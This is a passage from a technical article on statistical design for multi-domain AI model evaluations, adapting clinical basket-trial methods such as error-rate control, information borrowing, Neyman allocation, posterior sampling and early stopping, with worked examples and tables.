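The company that wants to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one therefore needs 171 items per domain instead of 83, or about 2,050 in total instead of 1,000. If it applies the correction but still tests only 83 items per domain, the power of each domain's test falls from 80% to 32%.

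Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction also gives strong control and never has less power than the original. The evaluator ranks the domains by the strength of their evidence. The strongest has to pass at 5%/12, the next at 5%/11, and so on until one fails. If most domains pass, the later ones are tested at much looser thresholds.

Whether to correct for testing multiple domains depends on what the company will claim. If twelve customers each use the model in one domain, each cares about the false-pass rate in that domain, and a limit of 5% per domain may be reasonable. If the company publishes a list of the domains that passed, one false pass makes the list wrong, so the familywise rate is the right one to limit.

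A company that will claim only that the model is adequate in all twelve domains needs no correction. It makes the claim only if all twelve domains pass, so it can make a false claim only if every inadequate domain passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many domains are inadequate. But if each test has 80% power, twelve adequate domains would all pass only 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of making the claim, the company needs about 165 items per domain, nearly as many as with the Bonferroni correction.

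Trial designers also choose different error rates for different purposes. The phase II basket designs described earlier often allow a 10% false-pass rate in each basket. In trials meant to support a drug's approval, sponsors using conventional methods almost always limit the familywise rate to 2.5% across the main and secondary outcomes, according to the FDA.

### One bad domain among eight

A small example shows what happens to these rates under borrowing. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% in a bad domain and 90% in a good one. The evaluator tests 25 items in each of eight domains and gives equal weight to a domain's own score and the average of all eight:

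estimate = 0.5 × yᵢ + 0.5 × ȳ

This amount of borrowing is realistic. With one bad domain and seven good ones, the true means have a variance of 0.005 and the average sampling variance is 0.0042, so the normal model of partial pooling would give a domain's own score a weight of about 0.54.

The average includes the domain itself, so the domain's own score has a total weight of 0.5625 and the other seven share the remaining 0.4375. If all eight domains are bad, a domain's estimate has a mean of 70% and a standard error of 5.4 points. A cut-off of 78.8% then gives a false-pass rate of 5%. If the other seven domains are good, however, the bad domain's estimate has a mean of

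0.5625 × 0.70 + 0.4375 × 0.90 = 0.7875

This is almost exactly the cut-off, so the bad domain passes 49% of the time.

This happens because the score the domain needs on its own 25 items falls as the average of the other domains rises. If the other seven average 70%, the domain needs at least 85.7% to pass. If they average 90%, it needs only 70.2%, which a model with a true rate of 70% achieves about half the time. A separate test would require 85.1% in either case.

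The evaluator can bring the false-pass rate back to 5% by raising the cut-off to 87.4%, but this loses more power than borrowing had added.

| Rule | Cut-off | False passes, all eight bad | False passes, one bad and seven good | Power, one bad and seven good | Power, one good and seven bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tests | 85.1% | 5% | 5% | 79% | 79% |
| Borrowing, cut-off set for eight bad domains | 78.8% | 5% | 49% | above 99% | 74% |
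| Borrowing, cut-off set for one bad domain | 87.4% | below 0.1% | 5% | 65% | 5% |

With the higher cut-off, the power to pass a good domain is 65% when one of the others is bad and 77% when all eight are good. Separate tests have more power in both cases. These figures use the normal approximation. Because successes come in whole numbers, an actual separate test would require 22 successes out of 25, with a false-pass rate of 3% and a power of 76%.

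Even the last row doesn't achieve strong control, because its 5% rate assumes that the model succeeds 90% of the time in the good domains. If the model never failed there, the bad domain would pass 20% of the time. A cut-off of 91.6% would cover this case too, but a good domain would then pass only 32% of the time, even if all eight were good.

### Why strong control removes the benefit

A different way of borrowing would not solve the problem. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, consider a new trial that borrows from an older one whose results are already known. They prove that if the new trial must keep its type I error rate below a fixed limit, no borrowing method gives it more power than ignoring the older results. This includes methods that borrow less when the two trials' results disagree.

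The older results can't change, so any rule that uses them amounts to a rule about the new data alone. For many common questions there is a *uniformly most powerful* test, which has at least as much power as any other test with the same error limit, whatever the true effect. In those cases, a rule that borrows from older results can't have more power than this test under the same error limit.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues consider a trial in 40 children of a drug already tested in adults, where a response rate of 20% or less counts as failure. Without borrowing the adult data, a 5% error limit requires 13 responses, and the actual error rate is 4.3%. In the adult trial, 12 of 40 patients responded. The paper tests several ways of borrowing these results. Each passes the drug if the posterior probability that it works exceeds 95%. With a hierarchical model, or a power prior that counts each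 adult as half a child, 12 responses are enough, and the error rate rises to 8.8%. A power prior that sets its own weight from the data requires only 11 responses, and its error rate is about 16%. Raising the threshold to 97–99% brings each method's error rate back below 5%, but each then requires 13 responses, the same as without borrowing.

The theorem requires that a uniformly most powerful test exists and that the analyst treats the borrowed results as fixed. Such a test exists for a one-sided comparison of a success rate with a fixed limit, which is the usual test in an AI evaluation. For many two-sided tests, a similar result holds among unbiased tests, which are never less likely to reject a false hypothesis than a true one. If the borrowed results were instead random draws from the same distribution as the new data, borrowing could add power, but the analyst would then just have one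 larger sample.

A similar argument applies to domains that an evaluator tests at the same time, if their samples are independent, although the second condition seems to exclude them because none of their scores are known when the evaluator sets the cut-off. Suppose two models have the same true success rates in seven domains, but one is bad in the eighth domain and the other is good. Scores in the first seven domains have the same distribution for both models, so they can't help the evaluator tell the models apart, and the best test uses only items from the eighth domain. If strong control limits the bad model's chance of passing there to 5%, the good model's chance can't exceed the power of a separate 5% test, apart from small differences due to rounding.

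Borrowing has more power in the middle row of the table because the 5% limit there applies to a different comparison, between a model that is bad in every domain and one that is good in every domain. The other domains' scores help tell those two models apart.

Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, point out that priors designed to limit the damage from conflicting data don't escape this trade-off. Comparisons of designs should therefore account for their different error rates. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, suggest measuring the error rate with borrowing, loosening the test without borrowing until it has the same error rate, and comparing power. In the eight-domain example, when the other seven domains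 are good, the borrowing rule has a 49% false-pass rate and power above 99%. A test without borrowing also has power above 99% at that false-pass rate.

### Averaging over plausible cases

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still think borrowing can be worthwhile, provided that the analyst gives up strict control of the type I error rate. They reason that a trial takes place in only one true situation. If the borrowed information is reliable, the decision is more likely to be right, even though the same rule would do badly in situations that are unlikely to arise. A Bayesian analyst would therefore average the error rates over plausible situations, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

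Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that all eight domains are good, a 30% chance that exactly one is bad, and a 10% chance that all are bad. The results below compare borrowing at the 78.8% cut-off with separate tests at the usual cut-off and at a looser one.

| Rule | Average false-pass rate | Average power | Chance that a domain is bad, given that it passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
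| Borrowing, cut-off 78.8% | 17% | above 99% | 2.7% |
| Separate tests, cut-off 85.1% | 5% | 79% | 1.0% |
| Separate tests, cut-off 78.7% | 17% | 97% | 2.7% |

Borrowing makes the wrong decision about a domain 2.5% of the time, compared with 18% for separate tests at the usual cut-off. Even an evaluator who considers a false pass ten times as bad as a wrong rejection would prefer borrowing to those tests. But most of the improvement comes from accepting more false passes. When both methods have the same average false-pass rate, borrowing adds only about 3 percentage points of power.

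The main objection to averaging is that the result depends on weights that are hard to check. If the evaluator moves the 10% weight from the case where the model is bad in every domain to the case with one bad domain, the average false-pass rate for the borrowing rule rises from 17% to 49%. The person choosing the weights may also work for the developer, who wants the model to pass.

A compromise is to set the cut-off using the average error rate over a published list of cases, and also report the error rate in each case. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024), in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, simulated a trial with four baskets of 24 patients and a fifth, added later, with 14. A response rate of 20% counted as failure and 40% as success, and the limit was a 10% false-pass rate in each basket. They used EXNEX, the model that allows each basket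 to stand alone. With cut-offs set at the global null, the fifth basket passed up to 29% of the time when the drug failed only in that basket.

Their alternative uses five cases. In each, the drug fails in the fifth basket and works in a different number of the other four, from none to all. The analyst simulates many trials of each case and collects the posterior probabilities that the drug works in the fifth basket. The cut-off is the value that 10% of these probabilities exceed. An analyst who thinks one case is more likely than the others can count its results more than once.

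For the fifth basket, this raised the required posterior probability from 0.84 to 0.90 and cut the worst false-pass rate from 29% to 13%. The worst rate for the larger baskets fell only from 19% to 17%. The fifth basket also lost power, dropping from about 61% to 53% in the least favourable case.

The same approach helps in the eight-domain example, but it doesn't remove the problem. Averaging the false-pass rate equally over the cases where zero to seven of the other domains are good gives a cut-off of about 84.3%. A bad domain then passes 15% of the time when the other seven are good, down from 49%, and the power for those seven is 90%. But the power for a single good domain among seven bad ones is only 21%. This may be acceptable for a model that already does well in most domains, but the test would usually miss the one domain where a weak model is good enough to deploy.

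### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods allows both approaches to error rates. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability. For an AI model, d could be its success rate in a domain, with a at 80% and c at 0.95.

The guidance describes several ways to choose a and c. A sponsor can set c so that the familywise error rate stays within a limit, typically 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complicated adaptive design, or whose priors contain little information. If the prior accurately summarises outside evidence, the sponsor can instead interpret the posterior probability directly. For example, if a drug has a 98% probability of working, the question is whether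 a 2% probability that it doesn't work is low enough. A sponsor can also choose the threshold by weighing the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one.

The sponsor has to report the design's *operating characteristics*, which describe how it would perform under stated assumptions. If the design limits its type I error rate, the sponsor must report that rate, the design's power, and the accuracy of its estimates and intervals. Other designs need the FDA's agreement, and for these the FDA asks for averages over a prior, such as the average power and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct.

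These averages can use a different prior from the final analysis. The sponsor will combine the *analysis prior* with the trial's data, and uses a *design prior* to generate the true effects in the simulations. The FDA wants sponsors to try several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. This partly answers the objection about weights, because it shows how much the averages depend on them. In the eight-domain example, the average false-pass rate can be 17% or 49%, depending on the weights.

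The FDA also advises against using the increase in the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows. It argues that an analyst who borrows favourable results has already assumed that the drug has some effect, so it is inconsistent to measure the borrowing by what happens when the drug has no effect. It adds that methods which adapt to the data borrow less when the new results look poor, which limits the increase. It prefers measures such as the *effective sample size*, the number of patients whose data would provide as much information as the prior. In the eight-domain example, the effective sample size would be roughly 25 borrowed items for each domain, in addition to its own 25.

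These arguments are less convincing for an AI evaluation. The evaluator tests a domain because the model may be inadequate there, so the design's performance in that case is what matters. Adaptive borrowing can also leave a very high false-pass rate, as it did in Chu and Yuan's simulations. The effective sample size helps explain how much a design borrows, but a customer can't learn from it how often a domain where the model is inadequate would pass. However, the simulations of prior-data conflict that the FDA expects include the case where the drug has no effect in the new population.

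Some Bayesian statisticians would go further than the FDA. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) cites Frank Harrell's view that tying Bayesian decisions to type I error rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the data. Ji writes that the exact effect of calibrating decisions this way is unclear and may need more research. Harrell's argument is strongest when everyone accepts the prior. When a developer and a customer disagree about it, they can both check an error rate for each stated case.

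The guidance is not binding. The agency asked for comments by 13 March 2026 so that it could consider them before starting the final version (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance was still a draft on 5 June, according to the trade newsletter Clinical Leader (*FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, 2026).

### What a simulation plan should contain

An AI evaluator usually has no regulator to approve the design in advance. The nearest substitute is to publish a simulation plan, with its code and results, before grading any of the new model's answers. Much of what the FDA asks of trial sponsors carries over:

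| Part of the plan | What to state for a twelve-domain evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Whether a pass applies to one domain, to a published list or to all twelve together |
| Success rates | The highest rate that is still inadequate, and the rate expected in a good domain |
| Error limit | The per-domain or familywise rate, and whether the limit applies in every listed case or on average |
| Data | The number of items in each domain, how the evaluator will select and grade them, and the model version |
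| Analysis | The statistical model, priors, maximum borrowing, cut-offs, software versions and random seeds |
| Reasons for borrowing | Why the domains should be similar, including any evidence that they are not |
| Cases | Every set of true domain means in the simulations, with weights if the evaluator will average over them |
| Alternative analyses | The results without borrowing, and with stronger and weaker borrowing |

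Choosing which cases to simulate takes the most thought. If all twelve domains have the same number of items and each is either good or bad, 13 cases cover every possibility, from no bad domains to twelve. If the domains all differ in size, there are 4,096 combinations. An evaluator who can't simulate them all should at least include the twelve cases in which only one domain is bad. Some cases should also have success rates close to 100% in the good domains, because better results there raise a bad domain's estimate further.

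The simulated items should resemble real ones. Most trial simulations draw each patient's result independently, but test items are often clustered, and simulations that ignore the clusters would make the false-pass rate look too low. If earlier models have complete results on the same domains, the evaluator can draw whole clusters from those results. If the evaluator plans to look at the results during testing, each simulated evaluation should include those looks, because they can also raise the error rates.

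For every case, the plan should report each domain's false-pass rate or power, the familywise rate, and the bias and interval coverage of each estimate. The precision of these results depends on the number of simulated evaluations. If the true false-pass rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated evaluations has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The margin falls to about 0.4 points with 10,000, the number Daniells and colleagues used for each case.

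The plan should report the same figures for separate tests, at both the chosen error limit and the borrowing design's worst false-pass rate. It should also state how much extra power would justify borrowing. If the simulations show a smaller gain, the evaluator should use separate tests. The evaluator can decide this before paying to grade any items.

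## Choosing which domain to test next

Most of the designs described so far fix the number of items in each domain before testing starts. An evaluator can also give some domains more items than others, or choose the next domain after seeing each result. The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know, because the allocation that gives the most accurate overall score can leave the weakest domain with very few items.

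### One overall score

Suppose a company wants a single success rate for a customer-service model, weighted by traffic. If domain i has a share Wᵢ of the traffic, nᵢ graded items and a standard deviation of σᵢ between item scores, the variance of the weighted average is

Σ Wᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ

One more item in domain i reduces this by Wᵢ²σᵢ² / [nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)]. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that giving each item in turn to the domain with the largest reduction produces the best allocation for any budget. The reductions end up nearly equal, which means that Wᵢσᵢ / nᵢ is about the same in every domain. The rule is therefore

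nᵢ ∝ Wᵢ × σᵢ

This is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. For items that a model either passes or fails, σ is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the success rate. Suppose the company has 300 items for three domains:

| Domain | Share of traffic | True success rate | σ | Items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | 60% | 95% | 0.22 | 137 |
| Technical support | 30% | 85% | 0.36 | 112 |
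| Contracts | 10% | 60% | 0.49 | 51 |

The overall score then has a standard error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 1.74 if items were allocated in proportion to traffic. Proportional allocation would need 331 items to reach the same standard error. The gain is small because σ changes slowly with the success rate. It is much larger when scores in some domains hardly vary, for example because the model solves nearly every task.

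If the cost per item differs between domains, the evaluator divides each domain's share by the square root of that cost. For example, if contracts cost four times as much to grade as items in other domains, their share relative to those domains is halved. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several AI judges with different prices and unknown variances.

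### Other goals, other domains

A company that wants equally precise scores in every domain needs σᵢ / √nᵢ to be the same everywhere, so nᵢ must be proportional to σᵢ², regardless of traffic. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) pursue a similar goal for an AI judge that scores the same answers repeatedly. They minimise the largest error in any answer's score.

To check each domain against a limit, the company needs every domain's true rate to be the same number of standard errors from the limit. The sample size nᵢ is then proportional to the variance σᵢ² divided by the squared distance between the domain's true rate and the limit.

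Finding the worst domain requires comparing it with each of the others. A standard rule from simulation research gives the other domains items in proportion to σᵢ² divided by the squared distance from the worst domain. The worst domain takes part in every comparison, so it gets σ × √(Σ nᵢ² / σᵢ²), where σ is its own standard deviation and the sum runs over the others. With the same 300 items and an 80% limit, the four goals give:

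| Goal | Billing | Technical support | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 137 | 112 | 51 |
| Equal precision | 34 | 92 | 174 |
| Finding the worst domain | 22 | 114 | 164 |
| Checking the 80% limit | 11 | 259 | 30 |

Contracts gets few items in the last row because it is 20 points below the limit, which even a small sample can show. Technical support is only 5 points above the limit, so it needs more. Aiming for equal precision and searching for the worst domain lead to similar allocations here because the weakest domain is also the noisiest.

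The conflict between finding a model's weak areas and estimating its overall score also appears in real benchmarks. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated models' results on eight multilingual benchmarks from small subsets of the questions, grouped by the ability tested. With 5% of the questions, sampling in proportion to group size found 62% of each model's three weakest groups. Giving every group equal weight found 70%, but the average error in the overall score rose from 1.86 to 2.19 points.

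All these rules use σ, and the last two also use the true success rates, so the evaluator has to estimate these quantities during testing. A domain very close to the limit can then use up most of the budget without producing a clear result. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an adaptive method that keeps retesting prompts it cannot yet place above or below a threshold. On three benchmarks, the method needed an average of two attempts per prompt to try every prompt at least once. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed an average of four.

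### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, is a simple way to test promising domains without ignoring the rest. To find the worst domain, the evaluator repeats four steps:

1. Compute a posterior distribution for each domain's success rate from its results so far.
2. Draw one random value from each posterior.
3. Test one item from the domain with the lowest draw.
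4. Add the result to that domain's data.

Suppose the model has succeeded on 9 of 10 billing items, 8 of 10 technical-support items and 6 of 10 contract items. With uniform priors, contracts would have the lowest draw, and so get the next test, about 78% of the time. The other domains would get the remaining tests, because their higher scores could still be due to luck. As results accumulate, the posteriors narrow and more of the tests go to the domain that really is worst.

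Ji, Logan and colleagues applied this method to image and text classifiers in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), changing step 3 to suit each goal. To estimate every group's accuracy, they chose the group where one more label would most reduce the weighted variance. The benefit depended heavily on the goal. Among the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image collection, posterior sampling identified the least accurate class after labelling 9.3% of the test images, while random sampling needed 96.9%. When the goal was to estimate accuracy in every class, most of the improvement came from using the classifier's own confidence as a prior, and adaptive sampling usually added little.

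An evaluator may have too many groups to test each one even once. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) describes a search for the worst-performing group among those defined by combinations of characteristics, such as age, race, gender and family relationship. A statistical model predicted performance in untested groups from results in similar ones, and the search next tested the group most likely to perform worse than the worst found so far. It found the worst group after about 100 group evaluations on census data and 50 to 70 on bicycle-rental data. However, each evaluation used labelled data for a whole group, so the number of labelled items needed was higher than these counts.

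Some failures also matter more than others. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) gave each of 70 airline-booking scenarios an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for irreversible actions. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. At each step, their method drew a failure rate for each scenario from its posterior distribution, multiplied it by the scenario's impact score, and chose the scenario with the highest result. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% for equal allocation.

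A simpler rule based on impact and the observed failure rate reached 82%, so posterior sampling explains little of the gain at this budget. The measure also counts repeated failures in the same scenario, so rerunning a scenario that always fails improves the result, although the developer may learn nothing new.

### The danger of a small pilot

The simplest way to use Neyman allocation, which is to estimate σ from a few pilot items in each domain and treat the estimates as correct, can fail badly when items are scored pass or fail. If the model passes every pilot item in a domain, the estimated σ for that domain is zero, and the domain is never tested again.

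Morikawa and colleagues simulated an evaluation with five groups, whose true error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. To measure the loss of accuracy, they compared each method's squared error with that of Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations.

| Method | Squared error, relative to Neyman allocation with known σ |
| --- | --- |
| Equal numbers in each group | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Pilot, then one allocation of the remaining items | 3.8 to 37.9 times |
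| Re-estimating σ after every item | 4.7 to 78.8 times |
| TS-Neyman | 1.0 to 1.1 times |

TS-Neyman applies posterior sampling to the variances. It draws a plausible variance for each group, calculates how much one more item would reduce the overall variance, and tests the group with the largest reduction. Some of the variances drawn for a group with a perfect pilot are still large, so testing continues there.

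The same pattern appeared when Morikawa and colleagues tested a classifier on real online comments, grouped by the classifier's confidence. Out of 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the lowest-confidence group and TS-Neyman gave it 695. The rule that treated its current estimates as correct gave it 1,506, leaving too few for the other groups. This rule's error relative to the ideal allocation's also grew, from 1.8 times as large at 100 labels to 33.6 times at 2,000, because extra labels seldom went to the groups with too few.

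In simulations with continuous scores, five pilot items per group were enough to remove nearly all the excess error. Pass-or-fail scores probably require more, because a model with a 95% success rate in a domain will pass all of the first five items 77% of the time, and all of the first ten 60% of the time.

Economists found related problems in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that Neyman allocation after a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split, particularly when both groups have similar variances or some outcomes are extreme. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves that the worst-case error of this rule is infinite for a pilot of any fixed size, because the rule can leave one group with no further observations. Setting a minimum share for each group prevents this.

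### Predicting where the noise is

Evaluators can use a smaller, cheaper model to identify which questions need the most testing before they grade the larger model's answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer every question ten times. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers varied, and used its consistency within each group to estimate σ for the larger model. They then graded a random sample of the larger model's answers in each group and weighted the group averages by group size. The overall estimate is therefore unbiased even if the smaller model is a poor guide to the larger one.

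On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of the MMLU benchmark, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that from simple random sampling. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations (the ideal) achieved 82.8%, equal allocation 90.9%, and allocation by group size 91.4%. The method's gap from the ideal is probably within the simulation's noise, since the method had the lower error at one of the five budgets tested. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision.

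The method limits how unevenly it samples groups by adding 0.75 to every estimated σ, even though σ itself can't exceed 0.5 for a pass-or-fail score. As a result, it samples no group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The groups contain questions of similar difficulty, not separate deployment domains, so the results support using the method for an overall score but provide little evidence about using it for domain scores.

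Pilot results from other tasks can also help estimate a task's variance. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts at a fixed set of tasks. Their method makes the same small number of attempts at every task, then fits a hierarchical model to all the results. A task with four successes in four attempts gets a small estimated variance if most tasks are very easy or very hard, and a larger one if success rates near 50% are common. The method then uses Neyman allocation to divide the remaining attempts among the tasks.

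The researchers tested the method on 107 benchmark-model pairs, using 1,024 recorded answers to each question. The table gives the average variance of the benchmark score as a percentage of the variance with equal numbers of attempts.

| Average attempts per task | Pilot estimates taken as correct | Bayesian estimate for each task alone | Pooled pilot | True variances known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
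| 8 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from not treating the pilot estimates as exact, and pooling across tasks adds 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. That range may understate the value of pooling, because Shen and colleagues tuned the competing methods on the test data and left their own untuned. Pooling also beat a version of TS-Neyman by 0.8 to 2.0 points. In the worst case, the pooled method's variance was 2.4% higher than with equal allocation.

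Waiting for the pilot to finish also takes time. At an average of eight attempts per task, the method took longer than an equal allocation with about the same precision, but at 16 or more it was faster. The savings apply only to a score on those particular tasks.

### When borrowing decides what to test

In speculative evaluation, pooling affects only where the remaining attempts go. The final score combines the pilot and the later attempts with weights fixed in advance, so a wrong assumption about similarity makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it. Pooling is riskier when the same pooled estimates determine both which domains get tested and which ones pass.

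Suppose a company tests ten items in each of twelve domains and requires a success rate of 80%. Earlier versions averaged 90% with a between-domain spread of 3 points, and the company uses these figures for partial pooling. In one domain the new version's true success rate is only 60%, but it succeeds on 8 of the 10 items. At that true rate, it would succeed on 8 or more items 17% of the time.

The domain's own results and a uniform prior give it a 62% chance of being below the limit, so it should be among the first to get more items. Partial pooling gives an estimate of 89% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which reduces that chance to less than 0.1%. Any rule that prioritizes uncertain or failing domains will then select other domains.

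With a fixed design, later items could correct the mistake. If the model were tested on 30 more items from the domain and succeeded on 18, it would have 26 successes out of 40, and the 95% interval from that domain's data alone would run from 48% to 79%. An adaptive design may never collect those items, because it stops testing domains that look safe. This weakens the usual defence of partial pooling, that a domain's own results eventually outweigh those borrowed from other domains.

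The errors are also lopsided. If a good domain looks bad, a search for failures sends it more items and usually discovers the mistake. If a bad domain looks good, the search leaves it alone. Even without borrowing, the average scores from such a search therefore tend to be too high, since unlucky scores get corrected more often than lucky ones. (Repeated looks at the data affect error rates as well, which is a matter for the discussion of early stopping.)

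One remedy is to limit how much the allocation rule borrows from other domains. In the twelve-domain example, the other domains count as much as 100 imaginary items, while the domain being estimated has only ten real ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also predict failure rates from the features of each scenario, but their prediction counts as only two imaginary trials, so a scenario's own results soon outweigh it. The prediction helped at budgets of 50 and 100 trials and made no clear difference at larger budgets. The company could also choose the next domain using direct estimates alone and keep the pooled estimates for the final report.

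### A minimum for every domain

Setting a minimum number of items per domain protects against misleading pilot results and inappropriate borrowing of information from other domains. Morikawa and colleagues recommend this because a method that optimises one average can neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness. The multilingual method by Liu and colleagues reserves one question for each group when the budget allows, but a single item can't show whether the model performs adequately in a domain.

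In the twelve-domain example, raising the minimum from 10 items per domain to 25 would require 180 more items. The chance that the model scores at least 80% in a domain where its true success rate is 60% would fall from 17% to 3%. The company would still have to look at the direct estimates, because if the model succeeded on 15 of 25 items in that domain, partial pooling with the old 3-point spread would estimate its success rate at 84%, above the limit.

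The effect of a quota depends on the goal. In the three-domain example, a minimum of 50 items per domain doesn't change the best allocation for the overall score, because every domain already gets at least that many. For checking the 80% limit, the minimum changes the allocation from 11, 259 and 30 items to 50, 200 and 50. This raises the chance that technical support scores below the limit, despite its true rate of 85%, from about 1.2% to 2.4%. Restoring the original precision for technical support would take 59 more items, or about a fifth of the budget.

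The evaluator should also publish the number of items in each domain. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury consider a scenario with few trials unexamined, and they warn against treating the absence of failures there as evidence of safety.

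## Stopping early, and dropping or adding domains

An evaluator who looks at results during testing can stop once the answer is clear, and can drop or add domains along the way. This can save many test items, but the usual error rates are calculated as if nobody looks at the results until the end.

### Simon's two-stage design

In 1989 Richard Simon published a two-stage design that many basket trials use separately in each basket. Suppose a company considers a success rate of 70% inadequate and expects 90% in a good domain. It starts with 6 items and rejects the domain if 4 or fewer succeed. Otherwise it tests 21 more and passes the domain if at least 23 of the 27 succeed.

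If a domain's true rate is 70%, testing ends after six items 58% of the time, the domain passes 4.9% of the time, and the test uses 14.8 items on average. If the true rate is 90%, the domain passes 80% of the time and the test uses 24.6 items on average. A single-stage test with the same limits on both errors needs at least 28 items. With three domains at 70% and nine at 90%, the two-stage design uses about 266 items on average, compared with 336 for single-stage tests.

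Stopping because success has become unlikely is called stopping for *futility*. It can't add false passes, because it only removes chances to pass. Without the early stop, a domain with a true success rate of 70% would meet the requirement of 23 successes in 27 items 5.9% of the time. But the early stop comes after only six items, so 11% of good domains fail at that point.

### Interim rules that pool the baskets

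An interim rule can also use results from other baskets. *Bayesian Interim Analysis in Basket Trials* (Huang, Chu and Lu, 2023) simulated trials that compared a drug with a control in four baskets. Each stage had 20 or 30 patients per arm in each basket. After the first stage, a basket stopped for success if the probability that the drug worked was above an upper cut-off, and for futility if it was below a lower one. The cut-offs limited the chance of any false pass to 10% if the drug worked in none of the baskets.

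The table gives the average power per basket when the drug worked in all four, and the false-pass rate in the fourth basket when the drug worked only in the other three.

| Design | Power, separate analyses | Power, hierarchical model | False passes, separate analyses | False passes, hierarchical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stage only | 29% | 49% | 3% | 13% |
| Two stages, early stop for success or futility | 33% | 60% | 3% | 12% |
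| Two stages, early stop for futility only | 39% | 43% | 2% | 11% |

The hierarchical model gained the most power when baskets could stop early for success. When the drug worked in every basket, allowing this also reduced enrollment to 113 patients per arm, from 160 in the futility-only design. Huang and colleagues suggest that, without stopping early for success, ineffective baskets stay in the trial and pull down the estimates for the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's advantage also shrank when the drug worked in every basket.

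Power was low partly because the futility rule was strict. In the design that allowed both kinds of early stop, the hierarchical model closed a basket unless the probability that the drug worked was already above 94%. The sarcoma trial of imatinib closed a subtype only if the probability of an adequate response rate fell below 0.5%. A strict rule is especially risky with pooled data, because poor results in other domains can cause a good domain to be closed before its own items have corrected the estimate.

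### Why repeated looks add false passes

Stopping early for success differs from stopping for futility because every look gives a bad domain another chance to pass. If the evaluator applies a one-sided test with a 5% false-pass rate at two equally spaced looks and stops at the first pass, the false-pass rate rises to about 8%. With five looks it is about 13%, and with unlimited looks a domain exactly at the limit will eventually pass.

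In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good models. The evaluator computed an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of items and stopped if it showed the first model ahead. The evaluator wrongly found the first model ahead in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single planned look.

*Group-sequential* designs correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five looks and a one-sided test at the 5% level, Pocock's rule requires the estimate to be about 2.12 standard errors above the limit at every look, instead of the 1.645 used for a single look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires about 3.9 at the first look but only 1.75 at the last, so stopping very early is rare and the final test is almost unchanged. The evaluator has to plan the looks in advance.

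### The dispute over Bayesian stopping

Many Bayesians say that no such correction is necessary. Suppose a model succeeds on 9 of 12 items. One evaluator planned to test exactly 12, while another planned to stop at the third failure, which happened to be the twelfth item. In a conventional test of whether the success rate is above 50%, the p-value is 7.3% for the first plan and 3.3% for the second. The same data are therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not under the first.

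With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50% is 95.4% under both plans. The posterior depends only on the prior and the relative probabilities of the observed results at different success rates, which are the same under both plans. This is the *stopping rule principle*, which *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses to justify Bayesian stopping in AI evaluation.

The principle holds only if the prior is fixed before the data arrive and the decision to stop depends only on the recorded results. Pilditch also requires items within a group to be exchangeable and to come in random order. If the easy questions come first, stopping early gives too high a score under any statistical philosophy.

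Critics reply that stopping early still changes error rates. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior checks after every item and passes a domain once the probability that the model's success rate there exceeds 80% is above 95%. Thirteen straight successes at the start are enough to pass. If the true rate is exactly 80% and testing ends after at most 50 items, the domain passes 14% of the time, compared with 5% if the evaluator checks only once, after 50 items.

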